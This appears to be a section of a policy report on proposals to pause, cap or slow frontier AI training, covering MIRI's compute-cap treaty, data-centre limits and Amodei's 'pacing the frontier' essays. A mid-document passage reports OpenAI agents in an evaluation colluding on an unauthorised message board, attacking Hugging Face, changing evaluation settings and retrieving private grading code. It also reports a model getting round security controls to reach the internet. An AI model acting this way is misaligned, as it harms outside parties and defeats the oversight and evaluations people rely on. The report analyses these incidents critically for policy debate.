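Accelerationists can make a strong case against these proposals on several of this report's five questions about each measure. Only the Sanders-Casar pause has an end that an outsider could easily check, and the Sanders-Casar ban has no end at all. A model's general power, rather than evidence that it was dangerous, would trigger a halt, so harmless models would be stopped too. A halt would also need either heavy criminal penalties or worldwide inspection. If the benefits of advanced AI are as large as many safety advocates themselves expect, the collateral harm would include a great many preventable deaths.

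*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* takes the criticism further, arguing that stopping AI "really would be like halting technology itself". It compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology, but most later ones depended on it. If AI becomes the source of nearly all economic growth, halting it would slow every field that relies on it.

Most of these proposals would let people keep using today's AI models but stop developers from training stronger ones. A closer comparison with electricity would be limiting the power of new generators in 1880 while letting everyone use the existing ones and invent new uses for them. That limit would have been a very damaging mistake, but inventors would still have improved steam engines, medicines and railways, as they had before electricity was available.

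A halt to frontier AI would similarly leave biologists free to develop vaccines and engineers free to build reactors, using existing and specialised AI. Their work would go more slowly than it might have with better models. That loss would be real and would grow every year the halt continued, but technology would still advance. The charge of stasis is much more accurate when campaigners also want to hold back computer hardware, because that would slow fields whose researchers have never trained a frontier model.

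## Proposals for a global limit on computing power

A halt in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue, so some advocates want a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train AI. An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, made this limit its main provision. The most detailed version is a full treaty of fifteen articles, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join. It would delay superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers could build it safely.

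### What the agreement would require

The rules for a training run depend on its size.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers submit all code and data, use only approved methods, and need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |

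A separate limit of 10^23 operations applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. The ban starts at a hundredth of the training compute at which state frontier AI laws require paperwork. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do, and to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms.

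To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. At a realistic speed, a cluster of this size would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could break the training ban only very slowly.

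Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and leave large data centres where they were. Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and other methods to check that nobody was using the chips for prohibited training. They could also require slow network cables between chips, because chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one. If inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

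The agreement would also restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. An international technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit. Countries would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, could then order an inspection at 24 hours' notice or call for sanctions. If a member had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence at a facility, it could, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facility, even in a country that had never signed the agreement. A country that left the agreement would have to give up its large clusters and its equipment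 for making advanced chips.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest, without settling the details, that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and the world had strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project. Any change to the agreement would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block the other from lifting or tightening the restrictions. The head of the technical body could lower the thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

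### What it would leave alone

People could still use existing AI models, whereas Buterin's emergency hardware pause would shut down most AI services while it lasted. Researchers could keep developing AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics. The technical body could allow training runs above 10^24 operations for self-driving cars or medical technology. Owners of home computers and small clusters would not have to register them.

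The agreement would affect some computing unrelated to AI. The rule on clusters depends on their speed rather than their use, so it would cover every supercomputer, including those that forecast the weather. Their owners could keep using them, but inspectors would need some way to check what the machines were running.

The export rules would go further, requiring members to get authorisation before selling any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better to a country outside the agreement, even if the chip was useless for AI. Factories have mass-produced such chips since about 2011, and phones, cars and many other products contain them. A country that refused to join could therefore lose access to much of modern electronics.

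### Why the limit would have to fall

Better algorithms would gradually weaken a fixed limit. Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model falls to a third each year. At that rate, training would be 243 times (3^5) as efficient after five years. A model trained at the legal limit of 10^24 operations would then be as capable as one that would have needed about 2.4×10^26 at the start, which is more than the state laws' threshold for a frontier model.

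The threefold estimate is uncertain and comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, which means the computing power needed halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months. Progress may also have sped up. Scher later studied models from 2023 to 2025 and found gains of 16 to 60 times a year, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher expected a gain of about 20 times over the following year, but thought anything from 2 to 200 times was plausible.

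| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^24 run would match after two years | Time until training is 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3×10^24 | 7.9 years |
| 3 times | 9×10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6.3 times | 4×10^25 | 2.5 years |
| 20 times | 4×10^26 | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 3.6×10^27 | 1.1 years |

Once training is 100 times as efficient, an unregistered cluster of 16 chips can spend a week training a model that would have required 10^24 operations when the agreement began. That model would not necessarily be dangerous, because the limit includes a safety margin, but the margin would shrink every month.

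Governments could lower the limit to keep up. At the threefold rate, it would have to fall to about 4×10^21 operations after five years, an amount that originally needed no approval. The limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall by the same factor, from 16 H100s to a fifteenth of one. MIRI estimates that most home computers have between a tenth and a third of an H100's computing power, so governments would have to monitor home computers too. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable".

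They would restrict research to avoid that outcome, though they accept that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. One study estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress at once. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that limits on chips would be useless. In *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, Barnett (2026) thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

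The problem may be less severe than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two innovations may account for most of the measured gains in efficiency between 2017 and 2023, and that their benefits depended on developers using more and more computing power. If so, a limit on computing power would also slow these gains, and governments could wait longer before lowering the limit.

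Other evidence suggests that research limits would be hard to define. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the improvement might come from better training data rather than better algorithms. The agreement's list of approved methods includes how developers select and generate data. But people also collect and clean data for many other reasons, and an inspector would struggle to tell which of that work could one day produce a more capable AI.

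### How far the measure widens

Scher and colleagues hope the research limits will do "negligible" damage outside AI. That is plausible for limits on training methods, but less so for limits on chips. The agreement would restrict advances in making chips useful for AI, partly because more efficient chips use less electricity and so are easier to hide. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some of the same manufacturing processes produce smartphone chips. Like PauseAI's ideas for limiting hardware, these restrictions could slow fields unrelated to AI, even though the agreement would let people keep making and selling phones and other products.

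Accelerationists can therefore point to a measure that starts with a few huge training runs and ends with limits on what scientists may publish and how fast computers may improve. This differs from the regulatory ratchet in nuclear power because the research limits are in the text from the beginning, so a government would know about them before signing. However, the technical body could later extend the list of restricted research if neither the United States nor China objected.

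The agreement could also expand to cover how people use AI. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If someone trained a model that could help build a catastrophically dangerous successor, governments would have to watch small clusters and find out what people were doing with their models. Other countries could never be sure that a government had deleted every copy, since the weights of the leading open models fit on an ordinary hard drive.

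Scher and colleagues exempted existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem capable of helping much to create superintelligence. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement, so by the same reasoning the exemption may no longer be safe, and an agreement signed in 2027 might have to be more intrusive than one signed in 2025.

Barnett sees this as a reason for governments to prepare now, while most AI chips are in relatively few large data centres and preparing would cost little. An accelerationist could instead argue that if a few years of progress can turn a limit on training into supervision of everyday AI use, a government that wants to avoid such supervision has good reason not to start.

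### "An exhaustive surveillance state"

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs at the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November 2026. According to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the same panel that a ban on AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

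Hendrycks's proposal was milder than MIRI's. He would exempt narrow models, such as voice models and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and would spend the pause making them more reliable and secure. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but AI companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. This supports the accelerationist prediction that safety advocates will ask for more over time, although he attributed his change of position to the companies' resistance.

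Whether Hodak is right depends on what inspectors would have to watch. Scher and colleagues list several kinds of inspection that countries already accept:

| What inspectors would watch | How many there are | A similar existing system |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Relatively few, and sites with over 10,000 chips are visible to satellites | More than 700 nuclear facilities under international monitoring, with over 1,400 cameras |
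| Chip factories | Two or three make most AI chips | Thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories under a 1987 treaty |
| Small clusters | Unknown, but probably thousands | Controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons, with inspections of suspicious sites |
| Researchers | About 5,000 at the top AI companies, and 70,000 who attend leading conferences | Nuclear secrecy laws, and a programme that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work |

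Hodak's description is exaggerated when applied to large data centres and chip factories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations two inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present. The pause Hendrycks proposed, limited to the biggest training runs, could begin with inspections on roughly this scale.

Small clusters would be much harder to find. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, and they give off no radiation for a detector to pick up. Although the agreement gives countries 120 days to register every cluster, its drafters expect the smallest ones to take two years. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16. To find them,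 the police would need sales records, informants and undercover operations, as they do for illegal drugs or weapons. These methods are intrusive, but most people who own no such chips would hardly notice them.

Monitoring researchers comes closest to what Hodak described. American and Chinese officials would interview scientists about their work, track where they were employed, and place auditors inside some organisations. Nuclear inspectors also interview staff, but a secret bomb programme needs uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge. Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without intelligence agencies noticing. They estimate that millions of people, possibly tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

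AI inspectors would also have less room for failure. The nuclear treaty probably limited how many countries acquired nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them anyway. The world has survived those failures, but MIRI believes it would not survive a single superintelligence built with present methods. Officials who hold that belief could always justify one more inspection, much as nuclear regulators could always justify one more safety rule.

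Scher and colleagues answer that the current path carries a greater risk of tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a serious danger, but it assumes that a superintelligence would obey, and their main argument is that nobody knows how to make one do so. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. A critic could reply that existing surveillance is a poor reason to add more.

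Hodak's warning is therefore wrong about the first stage of a cap but may be right about a later one. Governments could leave ordinary people's computers alone if research limits kept dangerous training dependent on thousands of chips. If those limits failed, governments would have to abandon the cap or monitor home computers.

Governments may never agree to a global limit. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours faster economic growth, says a fictional scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 rests on an "absurd premise". Scher and colleagues agree that governments lack the will to sign such an agreement today. They suggest starting with steps that would not stop any AI training: promises not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, domestic tracking of chips, and secure lines of communication between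 officials.

### Limits on data centres

Americans have had more success limiting computing power locally, mostly for reasons other than AI risk. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

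| Question | MIRI's agreement | Local limits on data centres |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it cover? | Large training runs, large clusters, and research on general AI and chips | New buildings full of computers, whatever the computers do |
| What triggers it? | The size of a run or cluster, or the subject of the research | A plan to build |
| What ends it? | Agreement between the United States and China | A later vote or a change in local rules |
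| What enforcement does it need? | Inspectors in every member country, sanctions and possibly military force | Local planning officials |
| What does it cost outside its target? | Slower progress in chips, and monitoring of other large computers | Less local computing for every purpose, and fewer construction jobs |

Data centres may run hospital records, video calls and climate models as well as AI, so a limit on building them restricts computing in general. MIRI's agreement would instead let companies build more data centres as long as inspectors could monitor any large clusters of AI chips. But the local measures do little damage to technology as a whole, because a company that loses a vote in one town can usually build in another.

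The national moratorium Sanders proposed in March 2026 would remove that option. It would limit computing power for running existing models, including those doctors and scientists use, as well as for training new ones. It therefore comes closer to a general restriction on technology than most AI safety proposals do.

A moratorium on new data centres is poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe. Companies could still train any model they liked in their existing data centres, and might cut less profitable services to free up computing power. The moratorium would slow the growth of the largest training runs, but some companies would probably build abroad instead. Barnett warns that spreading AI chips across more places could make a later agreement impossible to verify. Someone who wants a global cap therefore has a reason to prefer a few enormous data centres in known locations, the kind local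 campaigners most want to stop.

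## Pacing the frontier: the slowdown proposals of 2026

In 2026, many people who build frontier models began to ask for slower progress, which they call "pacing the frontier". They do not want a worldwide cap or a halt. Companies would keep training better models but take longer over each one, so that safety work could keep up.

### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a short statement that employees of frontier AI companies published in July. By September, 1,386 people had signed it, including Dario Amodei and some of the most senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

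The signatories worried about recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI models to build more capable AI models. If each model speeds up work on the next, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signatories wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

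The signatories asked for less than a slowdown. Like Carlsmith, who wants governments to "build the brakes", they wanted the ability to slow AI in case they needed it. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that this would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

Some evidence suggests that AI can already do parts of this research. The newsletter Noahpinion describes a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to propose and test ideas about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. However, the comparison was very small, with only two people working on one problem.

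### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the evaluation, not to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

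The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it alarmed researchers because the agents had cooperated without permission, broken into a company unrelated to their task, and sacrificed themselves to help the group.

### Amodei's first essay

On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already asking for someone to slow the race. Three days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to slow down.

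He gave two reasons. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents could do together. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also refused to treat the attack as one company's failure, since Anthropic and others had had similar but less serious incidents.

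Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give researchers plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Using the time to study these models is a better answer to Dwarkesh Patel's question, "Pause to do what?", than a promise that regulators will write rules.

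His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would let outside experts work inside it with much the same access as employees. They would check that the company kept its safety promises, and would report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said some agreements would need government support because they were legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.
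- **Talks with China.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them, while the United States kept its export controls.

Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it promised to do so. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the essay within hours, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026). Their endorsements were encouraging but included no commitments. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, disagreed, and Washington dismissed the idea as a hoax.

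### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an agreement on what he calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which made Amodei's first step something like an industry norm. They also agreed to guard against AI gaining unintended access to other systems, as OpenAI's agents had.

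The accord is "morally binding", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), and it leaves open the possibility of making its terms law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. But The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same meeting.

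The accord's terms don't limit the speed of development, so an accelerationist could sign it without giving up anything. But it shows that an administration hostile to a slowdown would accept outside scrutiny of AI companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up embedded evaluation. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying them.

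METR followed in October. Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but kept the right to remove some sensitive findings from their reports.

The first results came out on 5 November. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said that AI sped up the company's work a great deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, but described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

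The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July had been low, but found that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Without the review, the public would have had only the company's more reassuring account.

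But the public could not check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. That reason is sensible in a race, but it would also justify hiding almost anything important.

Gyges (2026) had predicted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would be too weak for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR's willingness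 to contradict the company's public statement is good evidence of honesty, but it doesn't give METR any power to stop a training run.

### The second essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for that power to be put into law. In the essay, which he published on 30 November, he rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but said that companies needed to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. He wanted a law for companies at or near the frontier, built on five principles:

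- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
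- An agency would stop companies from training or using models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards.

In September, Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. Parekh reports that Amodei now preferred capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. He opposed broad preemption of state laws and wanted companies that obeyed the new rules to remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

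Anthropic took some steps immediately. It delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, which would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better ways to detect misuse, and was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens who had already moved.

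Hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safety measures. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had itself delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got round security controls and reached the internet. But Parekh found no waiting period, enforcement or role for government in OpenAI's proposal.

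### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic is also trying out the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security. Amodei suggested that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Over six generations of models, Anthropic's waiting period would total 84 days and the legal one 360 to 540.

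The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose the new model makes research twice as fast. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do work that would have taken 30 days with the new one, so the wait costs them 30 days. In general, if the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *W* days causes a delay of

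*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

| Gain in research speed from each new model | Delay from six 14-day waits | Delay from six 60-day waits | Delay from six 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 2 times | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| 5 times | 67 days | 288 days | 432 days |
| Research stops during the wait | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |

This rule is well targeted because it hardly affects a company whose models improve gradually. It has the most effect when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is the situation that worries the signatories. It would work less well if research became so fast that the old model could finish building the next one before the wait was over. A company would then need a threshold instead of a fixed waiting period.

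The length of the wait should also depend on what people can learn in that time. METR published its findings three weeks after Anthropic announced its access, and 113 days after the date of the models it judged. Evaluators already inside the company might have finished sooner, but for a careful outside review, 14 days looks too short and 60 could be enough.

Checking that a company obeys would be difficult. The same engineers may use a model to fix a security flaw and a training program on the same day, and safety research can improve capabilities too. A company could also train a series of models, each slightly better than the last but none "significantly" more capable. Ten improvements of 5% compound to 63%. An evaluator with access to the company's records might notice this, but an inspector who visited twice a year probably wouldn't.

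### Too little, or the wrong people

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the positions on state laws and liability in Amodei's second essay but thinks it asks for too little. He objects that Amodei assumes, without argument, that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, careful work with present methods might only delay a disaster by a few months.

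Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to stay near the front so that its safety practices attract good staff and rivals copy them. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that even the best practices are "woefully inadequate", so the strategy speeds up the race without providing enough safeguards. Other critics agree. A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

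A different complaint is that the leaders of AI companies are the wrong people to set the pace. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, remarks drily that it would help if someone could do something about the problem. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

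The six-week delay and the staff transfers are evidence against Giansiracusa's view. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much damage. The complaint about who decides is harder to answer. Amodei says society must have a say, but so far Anthropic has chosen the 14 days, the evaluators, and which parts of the evaluators' reports the public can read. A law would give those decisions to Congress and an agency, while OpenAI's proposal would leave them with the companies.

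### China and the leading firms

Trump and many accelerationists think that slowing down would help China. Amodei's own figures give them a good argument. He says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new model doubled the speed of research, six waits of 60 to 90 days would set American companies back six to nine months, which could use up most or all of their lead. The six-week delay alone would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it.

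Amodei answers that the United States can slow China in other ways, mainly by tightening controls on chips, and has room to take reasonable precautions in the meantime. That works if the controls hold, but if they don't, the United States will need an agreement with China much sooner than his plan suggests.

However, the plan gives China little reason to agree. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's supply of chips, and he says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A Chinese official could fairly read this as a request to accept second place and let foreigners check that China stays there. The two governments might still agree on smaller matters that benefit both. For example, Amodei welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would not require either country to slow down.

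Accelerationists also suspect that the rules would protect the leading companies. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from the rules, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found little enthusiasm for the proposals outside Anthropic. Small companies would be exempt, but a new company that reached the frontier would need an agency's consent to continue. Anthropic would already have evaluators, lawyers and experience of the process.

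The waiting period would have the opposite effect. It applies to models that advance the frontier, so the leader would have to wait while companies catching up would not. This is a reason to doubt that Anthropic proposed it to protect its position, but it also makes the worry about China more serious, because Chinese companies are among those catching up. Accelerationists can make both complaints about the whole package, but not about the waiting period alone.

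### Should one company stop alone?

Some safety advocates are campaigning for AI companies to stop unilaterally, without waiting for Congress or China. The best-known reply is Scott Alexander's essay "Against SURA". Alexander prefers an agreed pause because, in his view, if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones will take the lead, and the world will lose that company's influence on its rivals and on the law. Mowshowitz would have the company's staff stop anyway.

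Mowshowitz and Alexander are partly answering different questions. Mowshowitz's argument is mainly about what a person may take part in, and it doesn't depend on whether stopping works. Alexander's is about what would make a catastrophe less likely, and it fails if the careful company is speeding up the race.

Geoffrey Irving's conditional version, in which a company stops but resumes if others don't join it, avoids much of the dispute. For example, a company with a three-month lead could stop for six weeks and still be about six weeks ahead if nobody followed. The company's loss is limited, and everyone learns whether rivals meant what they said about wanting to slow down.

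The plan works only if those rivals would like to slow down but are afraid to do so alone, because a rival that just wanted to win would use the six weeks to catch up. There is some evidence that this is their position. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote beside the employees' statement that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally and that everyone must coordinate. Senior people at several competing companies signed the same statement.

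Anthropic's delay resembles a short version of Irving's pause but lacks its most useful feature, an offer that competitors could accept. The company said it would extend the delay if its own safety work fell behind, not if others joined in. The day before, Google DeepMind had attributed the recent progress of its Gemini models to self-improvement.

### Is a slower rate a third option?

Hendrycks, PauseAI and others want frontier training to stop, and accelerationists want it to go as fast as possible. In principle there are many speeds in between. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who signed the employees' statement, says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate that is "still much faster than even today's".

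A 90-day wait for each new generation of models could leave AI progress as fast as it was before, if AI is about to speed up research a great deal. Suppose a generation takes six months to develop without AI's help and three months with it. Even if all capabilities research stopped during the wait, each generation would still take about six months. The public would still get better models every year, and researchers would have three more months to study each one.

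A 90-day waiting period can reduce risk if evaluators are able to find faults in that time and someone can then insist on repairs. If the danger comes from each new model rather than from each passing year, a company that waits and learns nothing runs the same risk as one that doesn't wait. The waiting period therefore needs embedded evaluators and someone with the power to block training, although that power could turn a slowdown into a halt.

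| Question | Waiting period | Power to block training |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it cover? | The use of new frontier models to build more capable ones | Any frontier model in training or use |
| What triggers it? | A significantly more capable model | Capabilities that have outgrown the safeguards |
| What ends it? | A date | Better safeguards, if anyone can build them |
| What enforcement does it need? | Evaluators who can see how a company uses its models | Licensed testers and an agency that can refuse permission |
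| What does it cost outside its target? | Later arrival of better models | The benefits of every blocked model |

A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a real third option between a halt and full speed. It ends automatically, doesn't restrict chips, data centres or existing products, and has the most effect when the danger is greatest. A 14-day wait is closer to full speed, but it is a useful trial of how to run a longer one.

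The power to block training has the same weakness as the companies' own thresholds, because it becomes a halt with no end date if nobody can build the missing safeguard. The agency's officials would also share the nuclear regulators' incentive to be too cautious. Amodei wants the agency to follow a defined procedure so that its decisions are not arbitrary or secret. The law should also require the agency to publish what evidence a blocked company would need to resume training, and to justify each extension of the block. Without those requirements, accelerationists would have good reason to treat the speed limit as a possible pause.
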